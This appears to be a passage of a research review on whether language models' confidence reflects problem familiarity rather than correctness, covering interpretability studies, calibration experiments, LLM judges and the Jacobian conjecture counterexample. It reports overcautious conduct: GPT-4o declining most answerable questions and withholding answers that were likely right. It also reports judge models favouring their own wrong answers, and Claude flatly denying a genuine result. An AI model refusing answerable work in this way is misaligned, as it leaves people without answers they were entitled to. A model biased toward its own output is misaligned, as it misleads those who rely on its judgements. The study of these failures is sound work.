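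Seo and colleagues got a different result when they used token probability as the measure of confidence. They told LLaMA to answer in one word and took the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. The AUROC on ParaRel was only 0.692 with the original split but 0.731 on new subjects, where it was higher than for the hidden state. This may be because these probabilities depend more on the answer LLaMA is about to give than on the subject.

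AQE doesn't measure familiarity, because sBERT can't detect which questions were in LLaMA's training data, except where the wording shows that a subject is popular. Most of the effect of having seen a particular question would therefore count as information about the model. The subtraction is also only approximate, because the two sources of information overlap and AUROCs aren't additive. Seo and colleagues limit their conclusions to quick factual recall and warn that multi-step reasoning may work differently.

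### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

The clearest evidence from inside a model comes from questions about people, films, songs and cities. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many separate signals called features. They classed a name as known if the model could give at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

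For all four types of name, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The unknown-name features were also active more often on 283 song titles released after the models' training cutoff, which links these features to whether a name appeared in training, not just to whether the models could recall facts about it.

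Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features artificially. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions, and could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature had a weaker effect, but it could make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The unknown-name feature also affects recall by reducing how much later parts of the model attend to the name when they retrieve facts. The changes were large, about twice the usual size of the model's internal state, so they show what the features can do but not how much they normally affect the model's behavior.

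*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks something. Features for known names and known answers suppress this group, which lets the model answer. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on a question about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, it answered with a seemingly random sport.

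The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-name features, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Recognising the name had stopped the model from expressing doubt but had not given it a correct answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this mechanism as a separate circuit for judging knowledge, which works without the model examining its internal state.

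However, this explanation is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also estimate that their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

These experiments test whether a model answers at all and don't measure its confidence in a finished answer. The Karpathy example shows a model being overconfident in a wrong answer to a question that looks familiar. It doesn't show the opposite error, underconfidence in a correct answer to an unfamiliar question. That error should be rare with names, because a model usually can't work out a fact it didn't see in training. A feature that lowered confidence on every unrecognised mathematics problem would do more harm,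 because models can solve some of these problems by reasoning.

Neither team looked for such features in mathematics problems, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that their result may be specific to factual recall. To test this directly, researchers could choose problems that a model solves reliably, half of them famous and half unpublished, and match the two halves for difficulty. They could then look for features that distinguish the halves, suppress those features while the model judges a fixed correct solution, and measure whether P(True) changes. A change would show that recognition affects confidence even when the solution stays the same.

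### Stated confidence and the internal accuracy signal

A model may have useful internal information about whether it will answer correctly and still fail to express it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for two signals in the internal states of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first was the model's accuracy, measured as the share of 50 attempts at a question that it got right. The second was the confidence it stated when asked to rate its chances without answering.

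For each signal, they trained a linear probe, which predicts a value from a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state. The weights define a direction in the space of possible states. In Qwen2.5-7B, predictions along the accuracy direction had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. The model therefore contained a good estimate of its chances even when nobody had asked for one. But the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction.)

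This result is weaker than it sounds, because even two random directions are almost at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions, and scores along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared the difference between the model's average states at high and low confidence with the difference between its average states at high and low accuracy. The cosine between these differences reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. This suggests that solving a problem can make stated confidence track accuracy less closely.

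Adding a multiple of the confidence direction to Llama-3.1-8B's internal state moved its average stated confidence on MATH problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. The problems were the same each time, so something other than the chance of success can control stated confidence. Using the accuracy signal to set stated confidence instead improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

Miao and Ungar didn't measure familiarity, so none of this shows that it controls stated confidence. They read the accuracy signal at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so the signal may not come from examining an answer. It could partly reflect the question's subject and difficulty, as in the experiments with sBERT. The experiment described earlier, with two matched versions of a model, could test for a bias by recording whether exposure moves stated confidence more than it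 moves the accuracy signal.

Different measures of confidence can also give different results for the same answer. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) describe a single example, a mathematics question that a very small Qwen model kept getting wrong in the same way. The model looked certain because its sampled answers agreed, but its hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty. A memorised wrong answer could produce the same pattern.

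### Trusting an answer because it appears to be the model's own

A model may judge an answer unfairly even after examining it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open chat models MMLU questions, each with a proposed answer, and asked for their confidence in that answer. The researchers put the same answer either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had written it, or in the user's part.

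| Measure | Average extra confidence when the answer appears as the model's own |
|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 |
| Stated phrase, such as "high" | 0.268 |

The experiment tested all four options for every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and the model had not necessarily chosen any particular one. The extra confidence therefore came from the answer's place in the conversation, not its content. The effect varied a lot between models. For confidence stated as a percentage, it was 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.354 for Qwen3 30B.

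This bias can raise confidence in answers to familiar and new problems alike, so it doesn't necessarily create a familiarity gap. It may even hide one, because confidence can't exceed 1. If confidence in correct answers would otherwise be 0.9 on familiar problems and 0.7 on new ones, a bias of 0.2 would raise them to 1.0 and 0.9, shrinking the gap from 0.2 to 0.1. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that calibration improves when the answer is presented as the user's, so studies of familiarity could use that format to keep confidence scores away from the top of the scale.

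### The feeling of knowing in people

Psychologists have long studied a similar shortcut in people's feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows an answer before recalling it. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) had people practise arithmetic problems and then decide almost at once whether to recall or calculate each answer. People often chose recall when a problem reused practised numbers with a different operation, although they had never learned its answer. Reder and Ritter conclude that an early feeling of knowing comes from familiarity with the terms of the question, not from partly recalling the answer.

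Schwartz and Metcalfe separated the two causes more fully in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*. They had people learn pairs of words, one serving as the cue for the other. Seeing the cue beforehand raised people's feeling of knowing but didn't help them recall the other word. Producing the other word themselves, instead of reading it, improved recall but didn't affect the feeling of knowing. In one experiment with general-knowledge questions, however, earlier exposure to the answer also raised the feeling of knowing.

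Familiarity is not the whole explanation in people either. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity acts first. If it is high enough, people search their memory, and the amount that comes to mind then also affects their feeling of knowing. This resembles the circuit in Claude, where recognising a name allows an answer to go ahead, but it doesn't show that the two work in the same way. According to Koriat (1993), the feeling of knowing predicts later memory performance better than chance, though far from perfectly.

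Koriat later found that people are more confident in a finished answer when most other people choose it too, whether or not it is right. On questions that most people get wrong, they can therefore be more confident when wrong than when right. A language model learns from text that many people wrote, so it might also be more confident in common answers. That effect would be different from recognising the question, so experiments should test it separately.

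### Asking models whether they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to rule out the shortcut that Reder and Ritter describe. They asked models a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. Their measure of self-knowledge is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where H is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know, F is the same share for wrongly answered ones, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model whose claims carry no information scores 0. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, H was about 84% and F about 53%, which gives a d′ of 0.95.

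Claude denied knowing the answers to about 18% of the questions, but answered 82% of those correctly when asked directly. GPT-5.2 denied knowing the answers to only 7%, and answered 54% of those correctly. The correct answers are clear cases of a model having low confidence when it judges the question alone, despite being able to answer it. It is unknown whether these questions were less familiar.

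To control for familiarity, Park and colleagues used questions about invented events, which a model can't have seen in its original training. They trained a small Qwen model on half of the questions and answers, and its accuracy rose from about 1% to 52%. They then used only ordinary trivia to train it to assess its own knowledge, and its d′ on the invented material rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the model was using its internal knowledge, not the familiarity of the terms.

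The control rules out familiarity from the original training, but not from the fine-tuning. An accuracy near 50% suggests that the model mostly answered the trained half correctly and the other half wrongly. If so, the model could predict success just by recognising a trained question. Adding some questions without their answers, as Yax and colleagues did with their puzzles, would make the test stronger.

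### Confidence before and after solving

Mathematics and code allow a fuller comparison, because a model has more to examine once it has written a solution. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their feeling of knowing from 0 to 1 before starting each problem, then to score their confidence in the answer after solving it. The 100 test problems covered text, code and images. The table shows six of the models.

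| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.818 | 0.737 | 0.465 | 0.528 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.764 | 0.873 | 0.495 | 0.408 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.751 | 0.829 | 0.369 | 0.455 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.165 | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.661 | 0.762 | 0.158 | 0.171 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.534 | 0.655 | 0.466 | 0.518 |

In five of the six models, the score given after solving separated right from wrong answers better than the first score, but the first score already achieved much of that separation. With 100 problems, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05, so most of the differences for individual models could be due to chance. Solving the problem made calibration worse in five of the six models. MiniMax M2.7 got only 27% of the problems right, so underconfidence alone can't explain its calibration error of 0.455 after solving,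 and it must have been overconfident in many wrong answers.

The first score may partly measure familiarity because the prompt asks for a gut feeling and offers reasons such as "I recognize this type of problem" or "the notation is unfamiliar". The second score isn't independent of the first, because the model sees its first score and the reason for it before it starts solving. A low first score could therefore lower the model's confidence in a correct solution.

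Cao and colleagues also built a system that uses both scores to decide when Claude Sonnet 4.6 should try a problem again. A separate step then chooses among the attempts by comparing their reasoning. Over 1,859 problems, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. On a test of 100 problems, accuracy was 47% with both scores, 45% without the first and 42% without the second. The uncertainty in that test is about 10 percentage points either way, which is too large to establish how much each score contributes.

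Confidence depended largely on the problem. Over repeated attempts, the second score had a standard deviation of 0.270 across problems, but typically only 0.048 across attempts at the same problem. Some of this difference is justified, since confidence should be lower on harder problems and several attempts may give the same answer. But the score was also poor at identifying which attempt was right. On the smaller test, choosing the attempt with the highest confidence gave the right answer on 44% of problems, the same as using Claude's first attempt, although at least one of four attempts was right on 53%.

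So even the confidence a model states after solving a problem seems to depend mainly on the problem, at least in this model. Familiarity could affect that confidence, but difficulty would produce the same pattern, and Cao and colleagues did not record which problems the model had met before. Repeating the experiment with matched familiar and new problems, and hiding the first score from the model in half the attempts, would show whether an early sense of unfamiliarity affects its final judgement.

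## Would correct new results be overlooked?

People can overlook correct new results when they use a model's confidence to decide which answers to read, even if that confidence is perfectly calibrated. The risk is smaller when they use confidence to choose among several attempts at the same problem. We can't learn how often correct results are overlooked by studying successful discoveries, because those exclude the results that everyone ignored. The best protection is a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, such as a program that verifies proofs.

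### What a filter discards

The calibrated model from the earlier example answers 700 familiar and 700 new problems, each with a confidence of 0.9 or 0.2. Suppose a user keeps only the answers with a confidence above 0.8.

| | Familiar problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before filtering | 560 | 210 |
| Answers the user keeps | 600 | 100 |
| Right answers among those kept | 540 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
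| Share of all right answers kept | 96% | 43% |

The user would notice nothing wrong, since 90% of the kept answers in each group are right. But the filter has discarded 120 right answers to new problems and only 20 to familiar ones.

Recalibration can't recover the 120, because it would give all 600 new answers at 0.2 the same value, so the user would have to keep all of them or none.

The user needs further evidence about each answer to better tell right answers from wrong ones. A check that passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would let through 108 right and 48 wrong. Only 69% of the recovered answers would then be right, which is still below the user's standard of 0.8. A check that passes 99% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones would recover about 119 right answers and 5 wrong ones.

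Recalibration does help if the confidence is simply too low. Suppose the model gives the 100 best new answers a confidence of 0.6, and 90 of them are right. The filter discards every new answer. Changing 0.6 to 0.9 brings back all 90 right ones. Comparing confidence with accuracy on new problems alone, as described earlier, shows which case applies.

### Ranking answers to different problems

A familiarity gap is most harmful when people compare confidence across problems. Suppose a research team can check 300 of the 1,400 answers. If it picks them at random from the 700 answers with a confidence of 0.9, about 43 will be answers to new problems, and about 39 of those will be right. The other 257 will be answers to familiar problems, many of which already have published solutions.

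If the team checks only new problems, it can check all 100 answers at 0.9 and 200 of those at 0.2. It should then find 90 + 40 = 130 right answers to new problems, more than three times as many. The model's confidence is the same in both cases, so the team can easily get this improvement by ranking the new problems separately.

Even in a separate ranking of open problems, those of an unusual type may rank lower than those of a common type just because they are unusual. A fixed threshold is also risky if the team chose it because it worked well on published test questions.

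### Choosing among attempts at one problem

If an unfamiliar problem lowers the model's confidence in every attempt by 0.2, the same attempt still has the highest confidence. Familiarity with the problem therefore doesn't change how attempts at that problem rank against each other.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use this kind of comparison to improve on majority voting, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the most common answer wins. Their measure is based on token probabilities. At each step, they take the k most probable tokens and calculate

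C = −(1/k) Σ log P.

C is high when one token has almost all the probability, because the other tokens then have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are large and negative. In the version shown here, the researchers average C over the last 2,048 tokens of each attempt, keep the most confident 10% of 512 attempts, and take a vote that gives more weight to the more confident ones. The table shows accuracy on three contests from 2025, with ordinary majority voting before the arrow and the confidence-based vote after it.

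| Model | AIME | BRUMO | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 82.3% → 87.4% | 93.2% → 93.3% | 69.6% → 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.1% → 80.2% | 93.3% → 91.2% | 63.3% → 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% → 99.9% | 86.7% → 89.4% | 92.9% → 88.9% |

The results for GPT-OSS-120B are the most relevant, because all three contests took place after its official training cutoff. With the confidence-based vote, the model solved about one more problem out of 30 on two contests and about one fewer on the third. Fu and colleagues attribute such drops in accuracy to high confidence in wrong attempts. When they kept 90% of the attempts instead of 10%, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT stayed at 92.9%.

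Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Believe Your Model*, got larger gains with a more elaborate method. They assume that the confidence scores of right and wrong attempts form two overlapping bell curves, and estimate both from 128 attempts at each problem. They keep the attempts that seem to belong to the higher-confidence curve, usually remove any that give the answer most typical of the lower-confidence curve, and take a weighted vote among those left. They also prompt the model to reconsider when its confidence drops during an attempt. On HMMT 2025, DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy rose from 69.1% with majority voting to 85.0%, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 62.1% to 65.7%. Over all the questions in five tests, the two models gained 4.7 and 2.7 percentage points.

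Confidence can therefore help find a right answer that most attempts miss, but this depends on how it is measured and used. In the test by Cao and colleagues described earlier, choosing the attempt with the highest stated confidence did no better than taking the first attempt.

Familiarity with a method or an answer doesn't cancel out, because it differs between attempts. Suppose six of ten attempts at a new problem use a textbook method that fails, and all six reach the same wrong answer. The other four use an unusual method and reach the right answer. If confidence is 0.5 in the wrong attempts and 0.9 in the right ones, the right answer wins the weighted vote by 3.6 to 3.0. If the unusual method lowers confidence in the right attempts to 0.7, the wrong answer wins by 3.0 to 2.8. The contest results don't show how often this happens, since they give only the accuracy of the final vote.

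Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers. Two correct proofs of a theorem may have nothing in common except their conclusion, so counting votes can't identify a correct proof.

### Declining to answer

A model can also withhold a correct answer before anyone can judge it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In a second round, they added a fifth option, to decline, and warned the model that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Every question did have a correct option.

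| Round | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had to answer | 637 | 363 | – |
| GPT-4o could decline | 300 | 134 | 566 |

Accuracy on the questions GPT-4o answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%, while the number of right answers fell by more than half. There were 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones, so about 60% of what the model withheld would probably have been right. (This is approximate, because the model's preferred answer changed on some questions between rounds.)

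Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence, measured by adjusted token probabilities, was 77%. By the threshold rule given earlier, that would be the best policy if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 3.3 times the reward for a right one. The cautious instructions may explain much of this. But GPT-4o was also too cautious when the researchers gave it an explicit threshold. When they told it to answer if it was more than 46% sure, it still declined about half the time at a measured confidence of 80%.

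The researchers also showed that an internal confidence signal affects whether a model answers. They found a direction in the internal state of Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated high-confidence from low-confidence answers, and shifted the model's state along it. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions when shifted furthest toward low confidence, and 7.0% when shifted furthest toward high confidence. Between those two settings, the share of all questions it answered correctly rose from about 20% to 50%, and the share it answered wrongly from about 14% to 43%.

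If novelty lowers this signal, a model will withhold some answers it would have got right. This remains a prediction, because Kumaran and colleagues used trivia questions and did not compare familiar questions with new ones. They also found that stated confidence helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after they controlled for token probabilities. Stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probabilities did, so a bias in it could lead a model to withhold answers that token probabilities support.

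Telling a model that wrong answers carry only a small penalty may not make it more willing to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers and found that several leading models did not adjust how often they declined. GPT-4o did respond to explicit thresholds in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because it didn't have to work out the threshold from a penalty. For research, it is safer to ask the model for its best attempt every time and record its confidence separately.

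### Judges that prefer predictable text

People increasingly use one language model to grade the answers of another, and the grading model may give familiar text higher grades. Researchers measure this familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probabilities to the tokens in a text. For example, if the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had language models judge pairs of chatbot replies for which people had already chosen the better one. Most of the models preferred the reply with lower perplexity, meaning the one more predictable to them, and most did so more strongly than people did. This was true whether or not the judge had written one of the replies. The researchers conclude that models favour their own text mainly because it is predictable to them.

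The study used replies from open-ended conversations, so it doesn't show that a judge would reject a correct proof written in unusual language. Predictable replies may also be clearer or better in ways that people care less about.

Later studies only partly support the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared judges' choices between answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. The judge still favoured some languages even when perplexities were equal. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed differences in writing style by having models judge selections instead of prose. Each judge should have found its own selections the most familiar, but it did not significantly favour them once the researchers controlled for their quality and the judge's strictness.

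A result on creative writing gives more reason to worry that new ideas would be overlooked. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge's scores with the perplexity of each text under the same model. The less predictable a text was, the lower the judge tended to score it on all 11 qualities, including novelty and originality. Original text is likely to be harder to predict, but badly written text is also hard to predict, so the correlation can't show whether the low scores were due to originality or bad writing.

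Using a different model as the judge may not help either. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. For products, every model chose GPT-4's description 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time. But the models favoured their own text over other models' text by only about 2 percentage points, which could be chance. If models share a preference for model-written text, a panel of models will have it too. That preference could count against a mathematician's unusual proof and in favour of an AI-written new result.

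Tasks with known answers give better evidence about correct results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) had models judge answers to mathematics, factual and coding problems, and found that much of their preference for their own answers was justified because those answers were better. The models still favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on problems they were bad at solving. This bias could matter for new problems, which a model is more likely to get wrong. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced the bias.

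On research-level mathematics, a judge may fail to separate right from wrong solutions even if it has no preference for any particular style. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that judges based on Qwen models gave most candidate solutions a score near the maximum of 10. A correct solution would be hard to find among so many high scores. Judges based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS models spread their scores more widely, which makes a useful ranking possible but doesn't guarantee one.

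### The Jacobian counterexample

At least some correct new results get noticed. In July 2026, an AI model helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. Separate checks confirmed the result, so nobody had to rely on the model's confidence.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog What's new, explains that a certain determinant determines whether such a map can be undone near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the original everywhere. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions he had found with the company's model Claude Fable.

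The announcement was a casual social media post, which Monash Lens quotes in the title of its article: "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx". Readers could check the counterexample themselves by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that checks in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, appeared the same day. Ramos and colleagues verified the map independently in Isabelle/HOL, another such system.

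The check didn't require an explanation of where the map came from. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen note that the AI gave none. They show that some simple properties explain which terms appear in the polynomials, but say the coefficients remain unexplained.

Famous open problems are an unusual test of whether confidence follows familiarity. Claude's training data probably included a lot about the Jacobian conjecture, including many statements that nobody had settled it, but no correct counterexample. Familiarity with the question could therefore lower Claude's confidence in a solution.

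In July, a day or two after the Jacobian announcement, Claude dismissed a report of such a result. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) describes the exchange, in which Cook asked what most mathematicians had believed before someone found a counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and asked for a source. This resembles the earlier cases of models calling genuine recent papers fake. But Cook's question did not include the map, so Claude could judge only the report and not the mathematics. Some doubt was reasonable because most reports that someone has settled a famous conjecture are wrong, but a flat denial was not.

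A success like this can't show how many correct results people or models discarded. Suppose a model produces 50 correct solutions to open problems, and its users check only its most confident answers and find 20 of them. The public sees the same 20 discoveries it would have seen if the model had produced only those. The Jacobian counterexample was also easier to notice than most results, because experts immediately look at claims about a famous conjecture. A correct lemma in an obscure field may get no attention.

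Checking a random sample of the discarded answers would give an estimate of how many are correct. In the two-level example, a team could check 60 of the 600 new answers that have a confidence of 0.2. It would expect to find about 12 correct, which suggests about 120 in all, plus or minus 60. This estimate is imprecise, but it would show that the filter is discarding many correct answers. A developer could do the same with its model's abandoned attempts, and could record the model's confidence before anyone checks them.

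### Remedies

Calibrating confidence separately for familiar and new problems helps when the model is underconfident on the new ones. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, and gets 180 of 300 familiar problems and 90 of 100 new ones right. A single correction would raise the confidence to 270/400 = 0.675, and a filter that discards answers below 0.8 would still discard them all. Separate corrections would leave the familiar answers at 0.6 and raise the new ones to 0.9, so the filter would keep all 90 right answers to new problems.

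The data is hard to get because someone has to know which problems are new to the model and check enough of its answers to them. Once developers use those problems in training, the problems are no longer new to later models.

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, try to avoid the need for such data. They start from the premise that a strong model is nearly always right, and confident, on the questions available for training. A probe trained to predict correctness on these questions has few errors to learn from, so it predicts success almost always.

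Their solution is to make the model temporarily worse at easy questions. One way is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model. Another is unlearning, which trains the model to do worse on chosen questions. They train the probe on the weakened model and then use it on the original one.

With dropout, the probe's Brier score on harder questions improved in 11 of 12 comparisons. In one of them, the original model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 24.7% of the GPQA science questions right.

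| Probe applied after the answer | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without artificial uncertainty | 0.494 | 0.551 | 0.685 |
| With dropout | 0.227 | 0.179 | 0.624 |

Calibration improved greatly, but discrimination got worse. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.247 would have produced a Brier score of 0.186, better than either probe's score, though nobody would know the right constant in advance. Dropout lowered the AUROC in six of the 12 comparisons. Hager and colleagues also conclude that the method mainly improves calibration.

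The method addresses overconfidence on hard questions, whereas the problem here is underconfidence in correct new results. With dropout, the probe's average confidence in the example was at most 0.247 + 0.179 = 0.43, so a user who accepts only answers rated above 0.8 would probably accept few of them, right or wrong.

Developers can also train the model itself. *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, from MIT EECS, describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for calibrated confidence as well as for its answers. This could make the model's warnings more useful, but calibration alone would still leave the 120 right answers in the example at 0.2 confidence. As with DCPO, the training method described earlier, it could also widen the familiarity gap if the model learns to be less confident on problems it rarely solves.

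Checks that don't depend on confidence can recover correct answers at any confidence level. If the 600 new answers at 0.2 were proofs, and someone could translate half of the 120 correct ones into Lean, Lean's proof checker would accept those 60. It would miss the other 60 because it can only check proofs written in Lean. It would reject a faulty proof however confident the model was. Someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

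Tests do a similar job for programs, but less completely. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Tests are therefore most useful when their writers choose difficult cases without looking at the model's solution, since seeing it might lead them to repeat its mistakes.

When every answer can be checked, low confidence can delay a correct result but can't exclude it. Confidence matters much more when only some answers can be checked. A laboratory with 600 proposed drugs and the money to test only 20 has to rank them. It could reserve a few tests for randomly chosen low-confidence proposals, which would give unusual ideas some chance of being tested and show how often the ranking is wrong.
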